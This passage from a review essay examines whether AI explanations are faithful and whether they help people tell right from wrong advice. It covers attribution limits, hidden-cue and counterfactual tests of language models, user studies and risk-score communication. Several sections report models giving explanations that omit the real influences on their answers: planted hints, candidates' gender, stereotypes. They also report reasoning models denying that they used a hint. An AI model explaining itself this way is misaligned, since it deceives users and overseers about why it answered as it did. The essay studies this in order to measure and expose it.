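Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved a different limit in *The Attribution Impossibility*, and checked the proof by computer. When two inputs are closely correlated, no ranking of how much each input matters to a model overall can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it puts every input in order. For example, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, and another run on the same data may produce an equally good model that relies mainly on the ratio of debt to income. A ranking that reflects each model must change between runs, so one that never changes must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the two inputs tied.

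Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings of inputs in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which makes the ranking stable and shows near-equal inputs as ties. This suits a researcher who wants to know which inputs matter in general. But a defendant's score comes from a single model, which the average may describe badly.

These results all concern honest attempts at explanation. Work cited by Krishna and colleagues has shown that developers can also design explanations to hide a factor that influences the score.

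### Models that people can read directly

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can read directly instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasoned that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace it, and any simpler one must sometimes be wrong. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) build a similar argument into their definitions, classifying an explanation produced by a second, simpler model as either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

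The usual argument for complex models is that they are often more accurate. Lundberg and Lee give this as a reason for developing SHAP, although they agree that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Rudin disputes that accuracy and readability generally conflict when the inputs are meaningful, such as age and number of arrests. Designers can settle this for a given score by fitting both kinds of model and comparing their accuracy. They have little reason not to when there are only seven inputs, as in the COMPAS data.

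Another reply is that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. "With one arrest fewer, your score would have been 28.5" is true of the invented score, though it doesn't reproduce the formula. Rudin's argument works much better against simplified copies of a model than against true statements about single cases.

Readability also depends on the reader. Afroogh and colleagues point out that a model may be transparent to its developers and opaque to everyone else. A defendant can check a sum with two inputs, but probably not a list of several hundred rules. A formula that everybody can read may still be wrong, but critics can point to the faulty part, as they can with the care robot's rules.

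### Hidden cues and self-explanations

A language model explains itself in ordinary prose, so its explanation can't be tested by adding up shares. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested such explanations by inserting text into a question to suggest a particular answer, then comparing the model's answers with and without that text. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the inserted text shifted the answers significantly, but the models never mentioned it in their reasoning.

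Turpin's group also gave models ambiguous questions about two people from different social groups, with weak evidence that could make either person a slightly more plausible answer. The researchers found explanations that cited this evidence for choices that came from stereotypes, which concealed the social bias.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic extended the hidden-cue test to reasoning models, which write out steps before they answer. In these steps, the models did not always mention the cues they had used. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* also describes cases in which reasoning models used a hint but denied seeing one.

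A failure on this test is strong evidence that the explanation left out a cause, but it is less clear whether the rest of the explanation is false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider an option more closely, and the reasons it then lists might still influence the answer. But the explanation still misleads a reader who wants to know whether the answer would have been the same without the hint.

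Passing the test shows even less, because an explanation that mentions a planted cue may still omit other influences. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add that such cues change newer models' answers less often. When a cue doesn't change the answer, the explanation has no effect of the cue to omit, so the test can't show whether the explanation is faithful.

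### Changing one concept at a time

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests the influence of information already in a question instead of planting a cue. In one example, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether a man of 54 or a woman of 26 was better qualified as a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

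To measure faithfulness systematically, Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and write versions in which one concept was missing or different. They collected 50 answers to each version from the model under test. A concept's causal effect is how far the distribution of answers shifts when the concept changes, and its implied effect is how often the model's explanations present it as an influence. They defined faithfulness as the correlation between the two, so it is high if the model mentions influential concepts often and others rarely.

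| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

These figures are rough because there were only 30 questions of each type. The 90% interval for GPT-4o on the social-bias questions runs from 0.24 to 0.86, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

In one medical question, a 19-year-old woman with signs of an eating disorder refuses further treatment. Claude's explanations mentioned her refusal 96% of the time, although changing it had a fairly small effect on the answers (0.10). They never mentioned her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect of any concept (0.32). A doctor reading them would have thought that her refusal strongly influenced the advice and that her mental state did not.

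Another question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, and explained that the situation was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed any mention of the men's wealth, it often picked the man who had asked for help, although the situation was no less ambiguous. The original explanation was therefore unfaithful, even though it accompanied the better answer. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training had taught the model to avoid picking someone when social groups are involved.

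Explanations can score a high correlation and still leave out an important factor. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake-sale question, although its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, which substantially affected its answers. The measure also ignores direction, so an explanation that described a candidate's age as an advantage would be rated faithful even if her age had counted against her.

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that such tests suit language models. The same question can produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change an answer. A model may also rely on its training instead of the text. Some models still label a review positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses a feeling. Taking 50 answers per version deals with the variation between runs. To account for the effect of trivial edits, researchers could also make edits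 that shouldn't matter, and count a concept as influential only if changing it has a clearly larger effect. If a model gives the same label without the removed words, an explanation that cites them is wrong about their influence, so such a case seems more a result of the test than an objection to it.

### Predicting a model's answers to similar questions

Mayne and colleagues start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, yes-or-no questions from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Other language models saw a question and one model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to a second question that usually differed in one or two details. They made these predictions with and without the model's explanation,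 for 7,000 pairs of questions.

The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Claude Opus 4.5, the predictors were right 74.0% of the time without explanations and 81.4% with them. This gain of 7.4 points is 28% of the 26 points possible. Every model's explanations helped on average, and gains by this measure ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for a small Gemma 3 model.

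This is good evidence against dismissing self-explanations altogether, but weaker evidence that models report on their own workings. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 family. Models with no access to the original model's computation could therefore provide about nine-tenths of the benefit. The remaining advantage is small but appeared in all five families, which is some evidence that self-explanation involves a degree of introspection.

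Part of the gain comes from correcting the predictors. Without explanations, they too often predicted that a changed detail would change the answer. gpt-oss-20b made this mistake in 35% of the cases in which the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 18%. The two strongest predictors made fewer such mistakes and improved by only about 5 percentage points overall, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

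Some explanations can also fail badly even when the average gain is high. For the larger models, about 6% to 9% of explanations led all the predictors to the wrong answer. A hospital could infer from a high gain that explanations are usually informative about similar cases, but a doctor could still be reading a misleading one.

### Explanations of moral judgements

Moral dilemmas produced the lowest gain of the seven datasets, 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. In these dilemmas, a car must either continue or swerve, and different people die in each case. For some models, the explanations made the predictors less accurate, with a gain of −30% for one Gemma 3 model. Mayne and colleagues warn that the datasets differ in many ways, so the low figure may not be due to the moral content alone.

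In one dilemma, four men would die if the car continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The men died in both versions, so the stated principle does not explain its choices. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Each model answered each version only once, so chance may have played a part, but a reader of the first explanation would have had no reason to suspect that gender mattered.

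Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, asked people and language models to judge 500 short cases and, for many of them, to select their moral reasons from a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority human verdict about 88% of the time, but their reasons matched less well. For everyday moral cases, overlap was the number of principles both parties selected divided by the number either selected. If one chose harm and respect and the other harm and justice, the overlap would be one third. The average overlap was 0.35 between a person and a model, 0.42 between two people and 0.69 between two of the leading models.

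Machidon and colleagues conclude that agreement in verdicts can hide different moral reasons. But the gap between people and models is modest, given how much people differ among themselves. The similarity among the models is more striking, and it makes a second model's matching reasons poor confirmation of the first's. As the researchers say, none of this tests faithfulness, because a model can select the same principle as a person without having used it to reach the verdict.

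Moral language may be particularly easy to produce without the corresponding reasoning. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) uses the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, the highest of which appeals to universal principles. Models consistently use the language of that stage, which the paper suggests may be a surface effect of training and not a sign of underlying beliefs. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that explicit deliberation makes moral verdicts only slightly more stable. If rewording a case changes the verdict, an explanation that cites only moral principles leaves out the wording as a cause.

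Researchers can also look for moral considerations inside a model by training a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a particular kind of information in the model's internal activity. But *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an accurate probe does not show that the information affects the answer. A model might represent the fact that a patient is competent without using it to decide whether to respect her refusal. To test whether the model uses it, researchers would have to alter that representation and see whether the verdict changes.

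## Experiments on whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad

Explanations can help one language model predict another's answers, but a person who receives advice has to decide whether to follow it. Researchers can test whether explanations help with this decision by giving some people the advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation. Some of the advice has to be wrong so that researchers can see whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad or only make them more likely to accept it.

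### Empty and misleading explanations

People sometimes respond to the mere presence of a reason. In an experiment published in 1978 by the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues, someone asked people at a photocopier for permission to go first. Each request came with no reason, a real reason (being in a rush) or an empty one (having to make copies). The table shows how many people agreed.

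| Size of the favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| 20 pages | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked almost as well as the real one for the small favour, but it had no effect for the larger favour, where the real reason raised agreement by 18 percentage points. The groups were small, and later work suggests that a reason's content may matter even for small favours. In a partial replication in 1985, Valerie Folkes found that people were less willing to help when the reason was within the asker's control.

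In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested whether empty explanations also work when a computer gives them. Thirty people used a prototype app that recommended food with no explanation, an empty one or a real one. Those who read empty explanations reported about as much trust as those who read real ones. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a difference, and it measured reported trust, not whether people rejected bad recommendations.

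In the same year, by contrast, Andrea Papenmeier and colleagues found that nonsensical explanations of a text classifier's decisions could lower people's trust in it, and that the classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did. The results may differ because an empty reason gives people nothing to object to, while words highlighted at random look wrong.

False explanations that look sensible are more dangerous. In "How Do I Fool You?" (2020), Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani explained a bail model that used race and gender. Some of their explanations left out both and cited correlated features instead, yet matched the model's outputs closely. People with legal training trusted the model far more after reading these than after reading explanations that mentioned race and gender. These readers paid attention to the content but had no way to find out that it was misleading.

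### Advice with and without explanations

Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign that their bar charts helped people follow the income model more selectively. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues used tasks on which people and the system were about equally accurate, and found that explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

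Comparing people who see explanations only with unaided people can make the explanations look more helpful than they are. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues avoided this by comparing people who worked alone, people who saw a model's predictions, and people who saw the predictions with explanations. Each explanation was a short rule listing conditions that were enough to produce the prediction, whatever the other details of the person being judged. The 300 participants each made 50 judgements, either about people's incomes or about reoffending, and learned after each one whether they had been right.

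On the income task, people who saw predictions were clearly more accurate than people working alone, whether or not the predictions were explained, and the two aided groups did not differ significantly. Without the group that saw unexplained predictions, the researchers could have credited the explanations with a benefit that came from the predictions. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent, but the explanations did not measurably improve this ability. Of the 200 people who saw predictions, 14 were more accurate than the model, and only 4 of those 14 had explanations.

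Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, also found no significant effect of explanations on overreliance. Their 298 participants imagined working in a student support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated system gave wrong advice about four of them. Half the participants also saw the three facts about each student that best supported the prediction, such as grades or tuition debt.

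This explanation was unlikely to expose an error. The researchers had picked the system's mistakes at random, so there was no faulty pattern to discover, and the explanation always listed the facts that best fitted the prediction. Many feature attributions shown to users have a similar bias, because a short list of the largest contributions tends to leave out evidence against the prediction.

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how such explanations affect whether people accept the answers. The researchers gave 308 people factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw eight answers from a fictional assistant, half of them wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.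 The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

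Discrimination is negative in the first two rows because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, where the wrong answer tends to look more likely than the right one. Explanations increased acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 4.6 points. Discrimination therefore improved slightly, but the researchers reported no significant difference between the two increases, so the improvement may be due to chance.

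Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well Theta's response justified its answer. When Theta gave an explanation without sources, the average rating was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from about two thirds to 28%, for both right and wrong answers, which probably makes people less likely to find mistakes.

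In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and found that many assumed its explanations described how it had reached its answers, particularly when it laid out steps or cited sources. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed. A fourth agreed with them and said that ChatGPT's explanations describe how a normal person would reach the answer.

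### Exam problems with half the answers wrong

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied which kinds of explanation help people who can't check an answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates who knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person saw eight problems from a very difficult engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, and judged whether each answer was correct. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

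There were five groups of 25 people, although the published percentages imply that two groups contributed only 24. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the model's reasoning trace, the long text it writes before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. A fourth read one-sided explanations, in which a different model argued that the answer was correct. The last group read two-sided explanations, with arguments for and against the answer.

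| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 53.1% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 58.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 57.5% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 60.4% |

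In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces and one-sided explanations made people accept more answers, and nearly all of the increase came from right answers. Overall acceptance rose from 57% with the answer alone to 64.5% with a trace and 66% with a one-sided explanation. The trace increased acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. The one-sided explanation added 13.6 points for right answers and 3.8 for wrong ones. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that both are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. If they were merely persuasive, acceptance of right and wrong answers should have risen about equally.

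Two further claims in the paper conflict with its own tables. It claims that only the two-sided explanation led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones, but the summary did so too. It also claims that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the tables, false trust was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for the one-sided explanation, 41.9% for the trace and 40.9% for the two-sided explanation.

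The experiment is too small to establish that these explanations inform people. In a rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent, the trace improved discrimination by 14.8 points (95% interval about −4 to 34) and the two-sided explanation improved it by 14.6 points (about −5 to 34). The evidence for an increase in acceptance of right answers is slightly stronger, since the interval for the trace runs from about 2 to 28 points.

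The paper's significance tests can't resolve this, because they use the two-sided explanation as the baseline, never the answer alone. Two of the twelve tests on acceptance and accuracy gave a p-value below 0.05. People accepted more wrong answers with the one-sided explanation than with the two-sided one (p = 0.017), and they made fewer correct judgements with the answer alone than with the two-sided explanation (p = 0.032). With twelve independent tests, at least one such result would occur by chance nearly half the time.

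A separate table in the paper gives simpler estimates of the same two differences, and both intervals include zero. The difference in correct judgements is 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The regression behind the p-values allows for differences between people and between problems. Allowing for differences between people normally makes a comparison of separate groups less certain, yet here the result looks more certain than in the simpler calculation. Two-sided explanations are worth testing in a larger experiment, but this one does not show that they work better than a reasoning trace.

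Arguments against an answer might help readers because a weak argument can suggest that the answer is right. In one example, the model correctly answered a calculus problem. The arguments against its answer listed errors that somebody could make, such as mishandling a substitution, but identified none in the answer itself. A reader who noticed this would have had good reason to accept the answer.

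Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, the highest share for any type, and for 56.5% of the reasoning traces. But the one-sided explanations were written by a second model that was given only the problem and the answer, so it had no information about how the first model had reached that answer.

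Feeling helped was also a poor guide to the answer. The published percentages for the reasoning trace allow the underlying counts to be worked out:

| Reader's view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

People accepted almost every answer when they found the trace helpful, and were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they didn't. The researchers did not assign people to find a trace helpful, and the problems may have differed between the two cases, so this doesn't show that unhelpful explanations improve judgement. But a designer who chose explanations by asking users which ones helped them understand would have picked the one-sided kind, with which people accepted wrong answers most often.

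### Explanations that make checking easier

An explanation can help readers spot an error if it makes the answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. If people have to read a passage to check an explanation of a reading-comprehension answer, they might as well answer the question themselves, or accept the system's answer without checking it.

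A simplified version of the argument is that checking is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *g* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the system is right, *g* is what the person gains by correcting a wrong answer, and *c* is the effort of checking. A good explanation lowers *c*. But if it also makes the answer more convincing, the reader's estimate of *p* goes up and checking seems less necessary. This could explain why the same kind of explanation reduces overreliance in one experiment and increases it in another.

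Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated system gave them a suggestion that was right 80% of the time. For some participants, the system also highlighted its route. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes, with 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Following a highlighted line takes much less effort than solving a maze of that size alone. The researchers had expected an effect in the medium-sized mazes too.

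They then made the explanation harder to use by replacing the highlighted line with a long list of written directions, such as "left, up, right". Overreliance was about as high as with no explanation, even in the largest mazes. The directions described the same route just as accurately, but people had to trace every step through the maze to check them.

Another version made errors obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, though with so few people the true rate may not be zero. The system also had to detect the error to colour the route, so it could have withdrawn the suggestion instead.

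In a further experiment with 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. If the system is right 80% of the time, catching and correcting every error earns an extra 10 cents per maze on average at the higher rate, but only 0.2 cents at the lower one. This result is a reason for caution about experiments that pay people a flat fee to imagine a decision, as Spillner and colleagues did. Professionals with more at stake may check more, but they may also have less time.

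*In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2024) similarly argues that explanations rarely help people and systems do better together than either would alone, because they rarely let people verify the system's answer. A maze is an unusually favourable case, since a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves the answer right. An explanation of a risk score cannot prove that a patient will get worse. At best, it lets a nurse check parts of the calculation, such as whether the system recorded the right symptoms.

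Kim and colleagues' experiment happens to test this argument, because three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred only in certain questions, so differences between questions may have contributed to the gap.

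Links to sources are another way to make checking easier. They increased discrimination by about 16 points when there was no explanation, and this time the difference between their effects on right and wrong answers was significant. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this gap may be because more careful people opened links. The links in the experiment were also real and mostly accurate, which links from language models often aren't.

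Adding an explanation to the links increased acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%. Some people may have felt that with an explanation they didn't need to consult the sources. Participants opened links slightly less often when there was an explanation, but this difference could be due to chance.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes people trust an explanation when they have a strong reason to get the answer right. The researchers ran two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. In one phase, each team agreed on an answer, saw answers and explanations from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. The teams' accuracy rose from 42.8% on first answers to 81.7% on final answers. A randomly chosen AI teammate would have been right 59.4% of the time, so the teams were choosing well.

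Explanations seem to have contributed little to this. The researchers watched recordings of the teams' discussions and noted why the teams revised their answers. The main reason was agreement with or between the AI teammates in 54.8% of cases, the players' own knowledge in 35%, and explanations in only 4.4%.

The researchers also compared the features of the explanations people chose with those of explanations for right answers. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question, as rated by a language model, were among the best signs that an answer was right. Players' choices followed more superficial features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations or used words similar to the question's. Citing specific evidence from the question was linked to both right answers and players' choices. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited such evidence.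 The tournaments were not a controlled experiment on explanations, so the AI agents that cited evidence may also have been better in other ways. But the result fits the idea that explanations help by giving people something to check.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

People may accept advice because they haven't thought about the case. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways to make people think: asking them to decide before seeing the advice, delaying the advice, and making them press a button to see it. In a task with photos of food, these measures reduced overreliance compared with showing people the advice with an explanation.

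According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. The measures also made people less likely to accept correct advice, so the drop in overreliance does not necessarily mean that they got better at telling good advice from bad.

Spillner and colleagues found the reverse. Half of their participants judged each student before seeing the system's prediction and could then change their minds. Their odds of accepting a wrong prediction were nearly 60% higher than those of participants who saw the prediction immediately (p = 0.001). The study found no sign that this effect depended on whether people saw explanations.

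The researchers suggest that people who had taken time to decide were more open to the system's view afterwards. This is possible, but the experiment did not test it. Everyone saw the same four wrong predictions, so the result may depend partly on those particular students. The participants had no money at stake, and their initial judgements were only slightly less accurate than the system's: 67% were right, compared with 73%.

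The two studies differ in their tasks, and Buçinca's group combined the results of three measures, only one of which made people decide first, so it is unclear which difference explains their conflicting results. A designer can't assume that asking for a first decision will protect people from bad advice.

Deciding first also changed how explanations affected reported trust. When people decided first, those who saw explanations rated their trust in the system at 3.34 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.20 for those who didn't. When people didn't decide first, trust was slightly lower with explanations (3.09) than without them (3.25). Reported trust correlated only weakly with how often people accepted the advice (0.25), so these differences are little evidence of whether people used it well.

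### Confidence figures

A confidence figure shows how likely a piece of advice is to be right, which most explanations don't. Zhang and colleagues found that these figures calibrated people's trust, since people followed the income model more often when its confidence was high and less often when it was low. But their decisions did not become more accurate. A figure of 60% means that four in ten such predictions are wrong, but people can't identify the wrong ones from the figure, and the participants had little knowledge of their own to help them do so.

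In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues studied what happens when a system's stated confidence is misleading. They had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, see a simulated system's answer to each and then decide whether to change their own. The system was right half the time and labelled each answer with high, medium or low confidence.

The researchers called a label calibrated if it showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, and miscalibrated if it did the opposite. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice with calibrated labels, but by only 2 after advice with miscalibrated labels.

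The puzzle experiment used "calibrated" in a stricter sense than usual, because its calibrated labels always pointed the right way. Zhang and colleagues' figures were calibrated in the usual sense, so a prediction with 80% confidence was still wrong about one time in five. The 20-point gain shows what people can do with nearly perfect hints, and a real system with well-calibrated confidence would help less. The puzzle experiment also had no group without labels, so it can't show whether people would do better with ordinary confidence figures than with none.

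Fregosi and colleagues found that people respond strongly to a system's confidence. People who were right at first were much more likely to switch to the system's wrong answer when it was highly confident than when it was hesitant. An index of this tendency was 0.46 for confident wrong advice and 0.14 for hesitant wrong advice. A second index, which measured how far people kept a wrong answer when the system gave the right one, was 0.54 for confident correct advice and 6.29 for hesitant correct advice, so low confidence led people to ignore a great deal of good advice.

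People rated the advice as slightly more useful when the labels were calibrated, 2.21 compared with 2.09 on a scale from 1 to 4. Confidence itself made a larger difference, with highly confident advice rated 2.48 and hesitant advice 1.87. A system that always sounded confident might therefore get good ratings while leading its users into more errors.

In the trivia tournaments, the AI teammates' stated confidence was also a poor guide. When the players and the AI disagreed, using it to choose the right answer worked hardly better than chance. Confidence figures can help people only if developers have checked them against real outcomes, as Zhang and colleagues did.

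### Meta-analyses

Experiments differ in their tasks, participants and explanations, so several researchers have combined the results of many. In 2022, Max Schemmer and colleagues combined experiments on explained advice. They found that people given explained advice performed better than people working alone, but they found no effect of adding explanations to the advice. Alufaisan and colleagues' income task showed the same pattern.

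In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a larger meta-analysis of 106 experiments. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07). Neither explaining the system's output nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to the second comparison.

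The analysis also found that combining people and AI tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. This is probably because people who are better at a task are also better at recognising which advice to reject. When the AI is better, people can improve on its results only by overriding its errors while keeping its correct answers, and the average explanation does not seem to help them do this.

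These averages measure overall performance, not how well people tell right advice from wrong, so they may hide changes in how people respond to each. They also combine very different explanations, such as a highlighted route through a large maze and a fluent argument for a wrong answer. The average effect could be near zero even if one of these helps and the other does harm.

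## Experiments with explained risk scores in courts and hospitals

Researchers can count how often people accept wrong exam answers, but a risk score is harder to check. If a defendant has a 30% risk of reoffending, the score isn't proved wrong whether or not they reoffend. Readers can also misunderstand the number before they read any explanation of it.

### What the number conveys

A probability measures how often an outcome happens among people with the same score. A decile only gives a person's place in a ranking divided into ten equal groups, and a percentile does the same with a hundred groups. In a hypothetical court, 150 of 1,000 released defendants miss their court date. A tool sorts the defendants by risk into ten groups of 100. Everyone in the highest-risk group scores 10 out of 10, but only 35 of them miss their date.

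These defendants have more than twice the average risk, so "high risk" is a fair description of them relative to other defendants. But a judge who takes 10 out of 10 to mean near-certainty will be wrong about most of them. A defendant's decile can also change while his chance of missing his court date stays the same. One of these defendants might drop from 10 to 6 if the tool ranked him against people with longer criminal records.

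COMPAS reports deciles. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) describe the different scale of another widely used American tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* The PSA gives points for nine facts about a defendant, such as age and earlier failures to appear in court, and converts them into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a new arrest and one for the risk of missing a hearing. A score of 6 does not mean a 60% risk. A separate table turns the two scores into recommended release conditions. Local officials choose this table to suit their policies and resources, so the same defendant could get different recommendations in two counties.

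Verbal labels depend on similar choices. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) explains that RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used for more than 15 years, uses thresholds to sort inmates into low, medium and high predicted risk. People disagree about where "high" should begin. In focus groups for *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2022), experts in criminology and prison work considered anything above 30% high, while some data scientists did not consider even 50% high. With the experts' 30% threshold, most people who score just high enough to be labelled high risk will not reoffend.

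It is reasonable to call a 30% risk of violence high, since it may well justify precautions, but the label misleads readers who take "high" to mean "likely". In an experiment that Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton report in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, lay people often predicted that an offender would be arrested again even when they had estimated the chance at well below 50%.

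Readers of a percentage also need to know which outcome it refers to and over what period. The PSA concerns arrests before trial, a scale developed in Pennsylvania concerns arrests within three years, and RisCanvi's developers trained it on reoffending within five years. Arrests differ from offences, because police don't catch every offender and sometimes arrest the wrong person.

Equivalent statements of a risk can have different effects. *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania* (Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier experiments in which people saw "1 in 10" as a greater risk than "10 percent". People also chose to commit more patients to hospital when told that a patient was 26% likely to be violent than when told that he was 74% likely not to be.

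### Tables, graphs, dials and icons

Pennsylvania's sentencing commission wanted to know how to present its new risk scale to courts. Ruback's team, which included two of the commission's staff, emailed a survey to criminal justice workers in four counties and got usable answers from 200 people, including 24 judges, 87 prosecutors and public defenders, and 73 probation officers. Each person read summaries of six real cases and estimated the chance that the offender would be arrested again within three years. They then saw the offender's score on the 0 to 14 scale, along with the rearrest rate for people with that score, and estimated again.

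| Case | Score | Rearrest rate for that score | Average estimate before | Average estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary 1 | 10 | 69% | 72.0% | 73.5% |
| Burglary 2 | 7 | 47% | 63.7% | 61.2% |
| Theft 1 | 4 | 26% | 34.9% | 31.4% |
| Theft 2 | 10 | 69% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| Drugs 1 | 5 | 33% | 47.6% | 44.6% |
| Drugs 2 | 4 | 26% | 63.7% | 50.1% |

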